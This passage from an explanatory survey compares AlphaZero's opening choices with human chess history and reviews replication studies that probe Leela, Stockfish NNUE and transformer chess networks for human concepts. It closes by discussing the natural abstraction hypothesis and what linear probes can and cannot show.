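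Figures for human play combine many players, including some who never vary their openings, so a single AlphaZero run is a poor match for them. The four runs average 49 percent for the Berlin and 45 percent for 3...a6, much like a community that considers the moves equal. With all other moves counted as one, each run has an entropy of 0.5 to 0.8 bits, while the average has 1.3. A collection of runs is therefore a better comparison for modern grandmasters, and it might make AlphaZero's play look even more varied.

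*Diversifying AI* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, describes something like such a collection, a varied group of AlphaZero players. The players prefer different openings and pawn structures, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new chess engine beats its famous AlphaZero*. Because the researchers set out to make the players different, the group cannot show how much variety would arise on its own.

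The table also allows a rough check on the effect of exploration noise, since all moves outside the top three together receive only about 5 percent. If noise shifted the same 5 percent onto unusual first moves, it would raise the human figure from 1.87 bits to 2.26, closing about two fifths of the gap to AlphaZero's average. Noise may well affect the first move more strongly, because few first moves are bad enough for the search to abandon quickly. Still, some of AlphaZero's extra variety probably arises because it rates many first moves as playable.

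The Ruy Lopez is one example of AlphaZero's preferences differing between training runs. Kramnik, whom players associate with the Berlin Defence, was among the authors who chose this example. McGrath and colleagues say they found many other such cases. They also call their comparison with human history narrow because it leaves out middlegame themes and the growth of human endgame knowledge.

### How openings spread among human players

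Human opening choices have causes that self-play lacks. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) describes several. In the eighteenth century, players admired a win in style. Declining a gambit, an offer of material in the opening, could seem ungentlemanly, and few games began with 1. d4. By the world championship match of 1927, taste had moved so far towards slow positional play that nearly every game was a Queen's Gambit Declined. Manners may therefore explain the narrow choice of first moves before 1800 as much as ignorance does. The 1927 match also shows that the best players of an era can concentrate on a single opening while the range of accepted openings grows over the century.

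To measure such influences, Lappo and colleagues analysed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019, all by players rated 2000 or higher. The share of games that began with each first move hardly changed over this period. Most of the widening that McGrath and colleagues found must therefore have happened before 1971, unless the very best players developed differently from the rest.

Lappo and colleagues start from a simple model in which players copy last year's games at random. If xₜ is the number of games with a certain move in year t and Nₜ is the number of games that reached the position, the expected number in the following year is

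E(xₜ₊₁) = Nₜ₊₁ · xₜ / Nₜ.

So a move with a 30 percent share this year has an expected share of 30 percent next year, and any change is due to chance. AlphaZero's search treats two equally rated moves in much the same way. The researchers then extended the model so that a move's share could also depend on how common it already was, on its results among all players, and on its use and results among the year's top 50 players.

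They fitted this model to three positions and found a different influence in each. After 1. d4, Black's main replies are 1...d5 and 1...Nf6. Players chose each reply somewhat more often than random copying predicts when it was rare and less often when it was common, though the deviations were at most 1.9 percent. In the Caro-Kann Defence, after 1. e4 c6 2. d4 d5, the capture 3. exd5 lost popularity as White's results with it got worse. In the Najdorf Variation of the Sicilian Defence, White's quiet pawn move 6. h3 gained popularity in step with leading players' results with it.

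Rare moves make sense in human chess because opponents may not have prepared for them. AlphaZero plays against itself, so it gains nothing from surprise. This difference could explain why a community of grandmasters keeps both 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 in use while a single training run does not, although Lappo and colleagues did not examine the Ruy Lopez.

Their model describes statistical patterns but cannot show why players chose their moves. Players who seem to prefer rare moves may instead have discovered new ideas in a neglected line, and the researchers suggest that computer engines and online broadcasts may have caused some of the effects. The start of the Berlin Defence's popularity is easier to date, because many players took it up after Kramnik used it to win the world championship in 2000.

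### Whether players adopted AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero has been one of the influences on human openings since December 2017. Players never had access to the program, so it could influence grandmasters only through published games and commentary, or indirectly through other engines of the same type. DeepMind released ten games at first and about 200 more a year later, and *Game Changer* followed in January 2019 with further games and explanations.

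The strongest claim that human players learned from AlphaZero comes from the economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta in their paper *AlphaZero Ideas*. Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) reprints the abstract. The economists treat AlphaZero's appearance as a shock from outside the chess world, which lets them attribute later changes in play to it. They conclude that Carlsen, the player with the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from the program, and that other players may have done the same.

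Carlsen's own account agrees with this. In June 2019 he said that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and he acknowledged the inspiration of AlphaZero and of the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen, who helped him prepare, gives examples from that year:

- Against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov's Grünfeld Defence, Carlsen played 7. Be3, AlphaZero's favourite move in that position, and then marched his h-pawn up the board to h6 to confine Black's king.
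- Against Wesley So, he sacrificed a pawn with 10...f4, where Black had usually played 10...Nb4. AlphaZero had found the sacrifice in a training game.
- Against Maxim Matlakov, he entered the Anti-Moscow Gambit, a very sharp line in which White gives up a pawn, and followed AlphaZero's treatment of it.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence of AlphaZero's influence than others. Pushing the h-pawn is an old idea, as ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* points out, and a player could arrive at it in many ways. An unusual pawn sacrifice at move 10 that matches a published AlphaZero game is much harder to attribute to anything else. Nielsen also had first-hand knowledge of Carlsen's preparation. But he was writing in *New In Chess*, a magazine whose publisher also published *Game Changer*, and he picked the games to illustrate his point.

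The sacrifice against So also shows that a player can borrow a move from AlphaZero without sharing its opening preferences. The experimenters had prescribed the first nine moves of AlphaZero's training game. According to Nielsen, AlphaZero rated Black's position as poor and chose 10...f4 as the least bad continuation.

AlphaZero's effect on players in general is hard to separate from that of other neural-network engines. ChessBase's article describes a line against the Grünfeld that became much more popular from 2019 onwards, when such engines came into wide use at the top level. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (2/2)* also traces Dubov's new ideas in the Tarrasch Defence to suggestions from the newer engines, so even Dubov's influence on Carlsen may come partly from engines. The rise of 6. h3 in the Najdorf is weaker evidence, because Lappo and colleagues connect it with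 the influence of strong engines over a whole decade, and their data end only two years after AlphaZero's first games appeared.

*Diversifying AI* also states that AlphaZero has influenced professional players, but it cites González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta for this and adds no evidence.

In his Marginal Revolution post, the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that AlphaZero contributed some ideas, including the advance of the h-pawn, the value of a pawn that has reached h6, occasional queen moves into the corner, and renewed respect for early twentieth-century openings such as the Queen's Gambit. But he thinks these ideas account for quite a small share of the overall improvement in human play and matter far less than the discovery of strong players through the internet. He also doubts that AlphaZero accounts for much of Carlsen's success in 2019, when Carlsen did not lose a game.

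Cowen gives no measurements, so his ranking is an informed opinion. It is compatible with the economists' main claim, because a player can adopt an idea without winning many more games as a result. There is good evidence that Carlsen took specific ideas from AlphaZero, but little evidence that these ideas changed how most players open their games or made them much stronger.

This influence hardly affects the comparison of first moves, because the human figure of 1.87 bits describes play at the end of the twentieth century, well before AlphaZero existed. A study that used games from the 2020s would be harder to interpret, because any agreement between human and AlphaZero openings could come partly from humans who had studied AlphaZero.

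## Whether the same concepts appear in other chess networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's parameters, so outside researchers cannot repeat the study on the network itself. They have instead studied other chess networks, which differ in their training data. Researchers can test whether human concepts arise without human teaching only in networks trained by self-play. They can still use networks trained on human games, or on another engine's evaluations, to check whether McGrath and colleagues' findings, including the late-layer decline for threats and imbalance, hold for other designs.

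### A second self-play network on the full board

The closest replication uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's training method. Volunteers' computers generate self-play games, and a central server collects the games to train the network. The project publishes its checkpoints, and its T30 family of networks has AlphaZero's design with 20 residual blocks.

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) probed 12 checkpoints from this family for eight yes/no concepts: check, a mate threat, a material advantage, a contested open file and, for each side separately, a capturable queen and doubled pawns (two pawns on one file). They used random labels as a control. They report that their charts for all the concepts bear "a striking similarity" to AlphaZero's. Leela first learned to represent check, and soon afterwards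 threats to the two queens.

This makes it unlikely that the patterns are peculiar to DeepMind's training runs. But the researchers compared the charts only by eye. The number of games between Leela's checkpoints also varies, so nobody can match them to AlphaZero's training steps or use them to confirm that the sharp rise comes at about 32,000 steps. The exact scores are not comparable either. Hammersborg and Strümke describe their procedure as the same as the original, but they set the penalty λ to 0.01 or 0.001, whereas the original study used 0.1 or 0.01 for yes/no concepts.

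The eight concepts are also the simpler kind, which a programmer can define in a few lines of code. They don't include Stockfish's scores for mobility, king safety or the whole position. The researchers also didn't model Leela's value head, so they did not test whether material starts to shape the network's evaluation before king safety does.

### Self-play on small boards

The same two researchers had earlier trained their own agents on 4×5 and 6×6 boards, which are small enough for a research group with modest computers (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*). The 4×5 agent learned from 25,000 self-play games and the 6×6 agent from 200,000, compared with 44 million for the original AlphaZero.

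They probed both agents for material advantage, mate threats, threats to the opponent's queen, and check. For each concept, they used 250,000 positions with the feature and 250,000 without it. No database of games exists for such boards, so they took the positions from games between the agents' own checkpoints, with random noise added to the choice of moves. The probes' success therefore does not depend on positions from human games, though it might in AlphaZero's case.

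On the 4×5 board, material became decodable first, followed by threats to the queen after about 30 rounds of training and mate threats after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that this order reflects how an agent wins early in training, when it gives checkmate only by accident. The side with more pieces controls more squares, so it has more chances to give checkmate this way. Because the queen controls the most squares, threats to it are the next most useful thing to detect.

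On the 6×6 board, material advantage and mate threats were decodable before any training. This complicates the comparison with AlphaZero, because a high score for either concept on this board is not evidence that the network learned it. Hammersborg and Strümke think that the larger network's residual connections carried enough of the input through its random layers for a probe to use.

The 4×5 agent never represented check strongly, although it learned to draw almost every game. A complete search of the game had shown that a draw is the correct result. The researchers had expected check to matter because it restricts which moves are legal, and they attribute its weak representation to the board's lower ratio of legal to illegal moves. But the 4×5 network also had no residual connections and only half as many filters per layer as the 6×6 network, which did learn to represent check. Either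 difference might be responsible. An agent can apparently play a small game very well without encoding one of its basic rules in a form that a sparse linear probe can read.

### What each layer of a newer Leela network favours

Later Leela networks are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let every square draw information directly from any other square, not only from its neighbours. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a 15-layer Leela transformer trained on self-play games.

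They did not probe for concepts. Instead, they fed the activations of each layer straight into the policy head, skipping the layers in between, and so obtained a separate set of move probabilities for every layer. They then asked how the moves that a layer prefers would change the concepts of Stockfish 8. If π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is the change that the move causes in concept c, the layer's preference for the concept is

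Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

summed over all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 60 percent to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and 40 percent to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 hundredths of a pawn.

The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, which mostly exposed the opponent's king and created threats. Later layers gave increasing weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats, until they favoured all four concepts about equally.

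This result concerns what the network does with a position, unlike a probe's score. Some of the shift may come from better play rather than a separate preference for safety in the late layers, because stronger players leave fewer pieces under attack. Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play a tournament against each other. Moves based on the raw input earned an Elo rating of 351, those from layer 11 (counting from 0) earned 1,117, and those from the whole network earned 2,268.

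To test for a real preference, researchers altered the activations at layer 13 in the direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 92.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, up from 88.6 percent, and shifts in random directions had much smaller effects. Puzzles often require a sacrifice, so this gain does not mean that the change would improve the network's play in general. It does show that a concept defined by Stockfish's programmers corresponds to something that affects the moves of a self-taught network.

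The tournament results also fit the suggestion by McGrath and colleagues that AlphaZero's last layers choose moves. In the Leela network, playing strength barely increased between layers 5 and 11, and the last three layers then added 1,151 points, more than all the others together. However, the two networks have different designs, and the policy head was trained to read only the last layer, which puts the earlier layers at a disadvantage.

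### Stockfish's neural evaluation

Stockfish adopted a neural network, called NNUE, in version 12. It is small enough to run quickly inside a conventional search, and it immediately raised the engine's rating by 80 Elo points. Networks of this kind learn from positions that engines have already scored, so studying them does not test whether concepts arise unaided. But version 14.1 still contained the old hand-written formula, so *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) could compare the network and the formula on the same 100,000 positions.

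Both evaluations gave the pieces roughly the values found in chess manuals. The researchers then predicted the network's evaluation by linear regression on the formula's thirteen terms, such as material and king safety. To measure each term's importance, they estimated its Shapley value, which is the rise in r² when the term is added to the regression, averaged over all the orders in which the terms could be added. The table gives these values for the network and for the formula. The "Winnable" term reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win.

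| Term | Network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Five terms for single piece types | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

Shapley values always add up to the r² of the full regression. The formula's total is 1 because the formula is the sum of its terms. The network's total is about 0.75, but Pálsson and Björnsson write that the terms explain less than 50 percent of the variation in its evaluation. They do not comment on the difference, and the two figures may come from different samples or fits. On either figure, a weighted sum of the old human terms leaves out much of what the network has learned about a position.

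King safety shows the largest relative drop. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the formula and the network favoured opposite sides. They found that the formula often overrates the danger when a rook or queen can immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluations of the attacker's chances were more realistic. They conclude that the network accounts for king safety but calculates it in a different and better way. A low score for king safety can therefore mean that a network has improved on the programmers' definition.

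They also fitted linear probes to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input. Accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable" but hardly changed for space. They did not probe later layers, because those compress the information heavily and split into eight separate branches for different numbers of pieces. Their study therefore does not show whether concepts become harder to predict in deeper layers.

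Stockfish's network adds to the evidence on look-ahead because it recognised forks (moves that attack two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote without searching. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that McGrath and colleagues had linked similar abilities in AlphaZero to its learning a policy and a value together. Stockfish's network has no policy output, so a network can acquire these abilities without one. Training on engine scores that come from a search might teach it to anticipate tactics in a similar way.

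### A transformer that learned from Stockfish

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of a late-layer decline outside AlphaZero. The paper probes a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. This network too had learned from an engine, using Stockfish's evaluations.

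Lomasov and colleagues used less exact concepts than the AlphaZero study did. They chose six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by strategic theme, such as center control or knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). They tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 with three kinds of probe. One is a sparse "concept vector", which should give a position with the concept a higher sum than a position without it. The others are a logistic regression and a small neural network that takes the whole layer as input.

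In layers 2 and 5, the concept vectors were right in about 80 to 85 percent of cases for the clearer themes. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the layers responsible for winning play move away from human thinking.

The decline appeared with all three probes, whereas in AlphaZero most concepts remained decodable and only a few faded. The way the probes read the network may partly explain the difference. The network reads a position as a string of symbols followed by a candidate move, and it predicts how good the move is from the activations at the final place in the string. Two of the three probes used only those activations. In late layers, that place may hold only the evaluation of the move, with information about the board held elsewhere. The neural probe read every place, but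 its accuracy was only 57 to 67 percent even on ordinary positions, so it was unlikely to detect any board information that remained.

Its poor results probably reflect a shortage of data. With suitable weights it could imitate the logistic regression almost exactly, so it should do worse only if training fails to find good weights. The whole test suite has 1,500 positions, and a layer has 1,024 activations at each place in the string, which gives far fewer positions per activation than in the AlphaZero study.

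Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the network still represents these concepts in unfamiliar positions. They used Chess960, a chess variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings don't help. They collected 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each theme, and had experts label them. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes fitted to ordinary chess positions and then tested on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

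| Concept | Concept vector, ordinary chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, ordinary chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
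| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in this table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average about 8. If each test used 40 positions with a concept and 40 without, the standard error of a single Chess960 figure would be about 5 points, so the drop is convincing as a general tendency but uncertain for any one concept.

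Lomasov and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. The probes could also be responsible, because they were trained on ordinary positions and may have learned features that only accompany a concept in those positions. Different experts labelled the two collections, which could also have lowered accuracy. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did even worse for several concepts, and the researchers suspect that such positions are harder for the network to interpret. But those probes had only 240 positions to learn from, which would be enough to explain their lower accuracy.

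Depth may be a poor basis for comparing networks. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network trained on human games to imitate players of whatever Elo rating the user enters. Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention units in turn, measured how much a particular move's score changed, and used the changes to calculate the average layer in which the network computes the move.

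Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average deeper for every type of move Litman measured, including blunders. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and about half a layer for forks by other pieces. The network's parameters were the same at every rating, so the depth at which a network handles a pattern can vary with its input. Litman did not probe for concepts, but his result is a reason not to read too much into the difference when a concept peaks in layer 5 of one network and layer 10 of another.

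### Whether AlphaZero supports the natural abstraction hypothesis

The agreement between AlphaZero and human players has attracted interest beyond chess because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth proposed. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a compact summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction. The hypothesis holds that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on them. The standard example is temperature, a single number that summarises the motion of many gas molecules.

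In the Alignment Forum post *ASoT Natural Abstractions and AlphaZero*, Ulisse Mini writes that the chess study has interesting implications for the natural abstractions hypothesis, because AlphaZero learned fairly interpretable abstractions, such as the conventional piece values, without any human data. He adds in a footnote that this is not that surprising, since chess is something of a toy example, but that the experiments still provide some evidence.

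The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the match would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose someone thinks AlphaZero was 95 percent likely to share many human concepts if the hypothesis is true, and 80 percent likely if it is false. Learning of the match should then raise their confidence in the hypothesis from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

There are good reasons to have expected AlphaZero's network to contain human concepts. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by McGrath and colleagues, argues that finding nothing recognisable would have been shocking. People invented chess, adjusted its rules and studied it for centuries, and the best grandmasters still often choose the same moves as AlphaZero. Many of the concepts are also closely related to the rules, which AlphaZero and human players share.

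The replications strengthen this objection. Outside researchers' results from other self-play networks match AlphaZero's on concepts such as check, material and threats to the queen, where a match is least surprising. King safety, as Stockfish's programmers defined it, depends much more on human judgement, and the evidence for it is mixed. It became decodable in AlphaZero, but it contributes little to the evaluation of Stockfish's own network. Nobody has yet probed a second self-play network for it in the way McGrath and colleagues did.

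Still, shared rules do not guarantee shared concepts. The agent on the 4×5 board had to obey the rule about check but never represented it strongly. The agreement between AlphaZero and humans on the full board is therefore somewhat informative.

The choice of concepts is a separate problem. Researchers started from a list of human ideas and checked how many they could find in the network. This can show that the network contains many of those ideas, but not that they make up much of what it contains. The LessWrong commenter makes a similar point about the probes' r², which falls well short of 1 even for concepts that count as successes. The commenter also doubts that a stronger program would be easier to interpret, citing endgame databases, which play perfectly because a computer has worked out every position in advance. Some of their winning moves have no explanation except that they work.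 AlphaZero's training only partly supports this view, since most human concepts became easier to decode as the program improved, and only a few later declined.

Even real convergence may have a more modest explanation. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another LessWrong post, compares it to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which have similar shapes because both had to swim fast. Learners that face similar data and pressures may arrive at similar abstractions, but these can change when the design or the training changes. On this view, AlphaZero and human players share concepts because both have to win at the same game. A commenter on the post expects a large overlap in a closed world like chess and much less in a strategy game such as Age of Empires, where a player can divide up the world in many ways and more depends on the path that learning takes. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*,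 by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, extends the test to AlphaZero-style agents that play Hex, but Hex is also a board game with exact rules, so this does little to settle the disagreement.

The same post notes that image classifiers and people agree on ordinary photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make the classifier label the picture a toaster. The two had learned different abstractions that happened to coincide on normal images. In a discussion of *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, a commenter guesses, without direct evidence, that Go networks may have a similar flaw. A network might track connected groups of stones by a shortcut that works unless the group forms a large loop, which is rare in normal games.

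Chess networks could have learned shortcuts of this kind too, and probes tested on ordinary games would rarely reveal them. A better test would use positions in which a human concept and its likely substitutes have different values. The Chess960 experiment partly does this, but it changes the whole position at once, so it cannot identify which substitute a network uses.

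## What a successful probe does and does not show

When a linear probe predicts king safety from AlphaZero's activations, the result directly supports only the claim that king safety can be decoded from that layer. A stronger claim is that the network represents king safety, meaning it computes how exposed the king is and not just something that usually accompanies an exposed king. A third claim is that the network uses king safety, meaning its forecast or move probabilities would change if this part of the activations changed.

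A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. For example, AlphaZero's input includes a counter of the moves played so far, and a probe might read that counter from layer 20 even if no calculation up to that layer depended on it. A network can also rely on a fact that it stores in a form no linear probe can read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation between human concepts and activations, not causation.

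### Why a low score can mislead

The L1 penalty can lower a probe's score even when the layer encodes the concept perfectly. In the hypothetical layer described earlier, one grid marks the square of the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. Suppose the penalty leaves the probe with nonzero weights only on the squares where 70 percent of these captures occur. The probe then outputs "yes" for those captures and "no" for everything else. On a balanced test set it is right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 85 percent of positions, which gives a score of 0.70, equal to the share of captures on the squares the probe still covers.

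A layer can also hold information that no weighted sum can extract. Pálsson and Björnsson showed this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Their autoencoder compressed the 768 numbers describing a chess position to 32 and rebuilt the position from them almost without error. Throughout training, they probed for two simple facts: whether White has a queen and whether it is on its starting square.

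The linear probe's accuracy on the 32-number layer peaked and then fell, while its accuracy on the rebuilt position was still rising or had already reached 100 percent. The rebuilt position can contain only what passed through the 32 numbers, so they must still have held the information. A small neural network used as a probe more closely tracked how much of the information they held.

The decline of threats and imbalance in AlphaZero's later layers could be an illusion of the same kind. But each layer has 16,384 activations, more than twice the number of input values, so the network has much less need to compress what it stores.

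A difference in judgement, which may lie behind the modest score for threats, can also lower r² sharply. Suppose there are two kinds of threat, A and B, which vary equally and independently. Stockfish scores them as 3A + B, and the network as A + 3B. If a layer keeps A and B separate, a probe can reweight them and match Stockfish exactly. If the layer keeps only the network's own total, the correlation between the two totals is

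(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.6,

so r² cannot exceed 0.36. The network would have detected every threat and still received a low score.

McGrath and colleagues suggest studying the errors in such cases. If a probe predicts a concept accurately in half the positions and badly in the other half, the two groups may differ in a way that points to a better definition of the concept.

### Why a high score can mislead

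A high score may come from a confounder, another quantity correlated with the concept. If a probe can read only a confounder whose correlation with the concept is ρ, the best possible r² is ρ². An r² of 0.75, the level that probes exceeded for Stockfish's total score, therefore requires a correlation of only 0.87. AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position is an obvious confounder for that score, since two strong engines will agree about most positions in human games. The probe might be reading that evaluation rather than anything like Stockfish's sum of separate terms.

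Testing a probe on new positions does not rule out a confounder. As McGrath and colleagues point out, it shows only that any confounder also works in those positions, which come from the same collection of human games. Human habits can themselves create correlations. Many players castle early and leave the pawns in front of the king alone, so a probe might predict king safety fairly well from the king's square. It could do worse on AlphaZero's self-play games if castling and safety are less closely correlated there.

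Using human games could also lower some scores, because AlphaZero never trained on them and its activations may be less orderly in positions unlike those from self-play. Testing the final network's probes on positions from its own games would show how much this matters. Hammersborg and Strümke's probes succeeded on their agents' own games, but only on small boards and for simple concepts.

A powerful probe can also learn the concept by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's activations. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random class that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The classes were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each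 word's class. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy, part of speech (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network did almost as well on the meaningless task as on the real one, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo encodes. The linear probe was nearly as accurate and much more selective, which supports the choice of linear probes in the chess study. But the linear probe still learned the random classes for most words.

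The random-number baseline in the chess study cannot detect this kind of memorisation, because it contains no rule to learn. A closer equivalent would be a fixed random rule. For example, a researcher could label each of the 64 squares "yes" or "no" at random and define a concept by the label of the king's square. A weighted sum of the raw input can calculate this concept exactly, so the score would already be high at layer 0. Comparison with the raw input would therefore show that the network had contributed nothing.

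A random rule that depends on both the king's and the queen's squares would be a harder test, because a weighted sum of the input generally cannot calculate it. If trained layers predicted this rule much better than untrained ones, part of the rise for real concepts might occur only because training makes activations more useful for predicting almost anything. The chess study had no such control.

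Researchers disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for them but objects that random classes produce a task unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same class, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure also reflects how hard the concept is to extract, and McGrath and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement to their probes.

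### Testing whether a Hex network uses its concepts

Probes alone cannot show that a concept affects play, so Lovering and colleagues combined them with tests of behaviour. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, in this case on a 9×9 board. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. One basic concept is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

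The researchers probed an eight-layer network for nine such concepts at 21 checkpoints. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept, and in the boards without the concept they scattered the pieces that would have formed it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which preserved all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. The probes detected two concepts known as ladders with high accuracy but low selectivity, so the high accuracy was weak evidence about the network. The researchers suspect that ladders are easy to detect because they occur along the edges, where few arrangements are possible.

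The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In most of these, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent loses unless it finds the right reply. For example, the opponent fills one of a bridge's two cells and the agent must fill the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts of this type to win games.

The complete program, with search, began to pass the tests before the policy head could pass them alone. Behaviour also began to improve before probe accuracy did, counting a 5 percent rise over the starting level as the first improvement. Both levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them through training.

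This order is plausible, but it does not mean that the search contains the concept of a bridge, because in a forced position the search can try the replies and find that most of them lose. A 5 percent rise in passed tests also does not represent the same amount of learning as a 5 percent rise in probe accuracy. If the order holds in chess too, the sharp rise at 32,000 steps shows when the network learned these concepts, and AlphaZero with its search may have acted on some of them earlier.

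The remaining two concepts concern cells that a player should not fill. One is the dead cell, which cannot affect the result whatever its colour. At the end of training, the agent still made such useless moves in 25 percent of the tests. It may still have recognised them as useless. Training rewards a win equally however long it takes, so a wasted move in a won position carries no penalty. In one such position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Failing a behavioural test is therefore clear evidence that the agent lacks a concept only when the failure also loses the game.

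The layer where probes worked best also varied between the agent's concepts. Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, as when a bridge completes a chain between the edges, and long-term if it is not, as when the same bridge sits in the middle of an unconnected board. Short-term concepts were easiest to decode in the final layers and long-term ones in the middle layers, and networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that recognising an immediate win may require information from the whole board, and therefore more depth, or that short-term concepts may sit near the output because they directly determine the next move.

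They see a similar pattern in the AlphaZero chess study, where the best layers for decoding check are higher than the best layers for decoding imbalance. The match is incomplete, because Stockfish's threats score, which they leave out of the comparison, concerns immediate dangers but is easiest to decode from an early layer.

Lovering and colleagues did not test whether a mistake in recognising a concept leads to a mistake in play. They also acknowledge that all their forced positions require the agent to interrupt a chain that is about to win, so one general skill could account for part of its success across concepts.

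### Measuring a concept's importance through play

Pálsson and Björnsson compared probe results with playing strength. They retrained the neural evaluation of Stockfish 15.1 several times, each time removing every position that contained a particular concept. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data. They used the loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance.

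| Concept removed from the training data | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and removing it made no significant difference. The researchers then probed the network's second layer on a million positions from human games, using a linear probe, a decision-tree method and a small neural network. They calculated how closely three readings of the probes correlated with the Elo losses.

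| Probe | Accuracy alone | Fall in accuracy when training omits the concept | Gain in accuracy over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Probe accuracy alone matched a concept's importance only moderately. For example, the knight pair and the bishop pair were almost equally easy to decode, but the bishop pair was worth about twice as many Elo points. Accuracy for the less important concepts also hardly changed when they were left out of training. A concept can therefore be decodable from a network that was never trained on an example of it.

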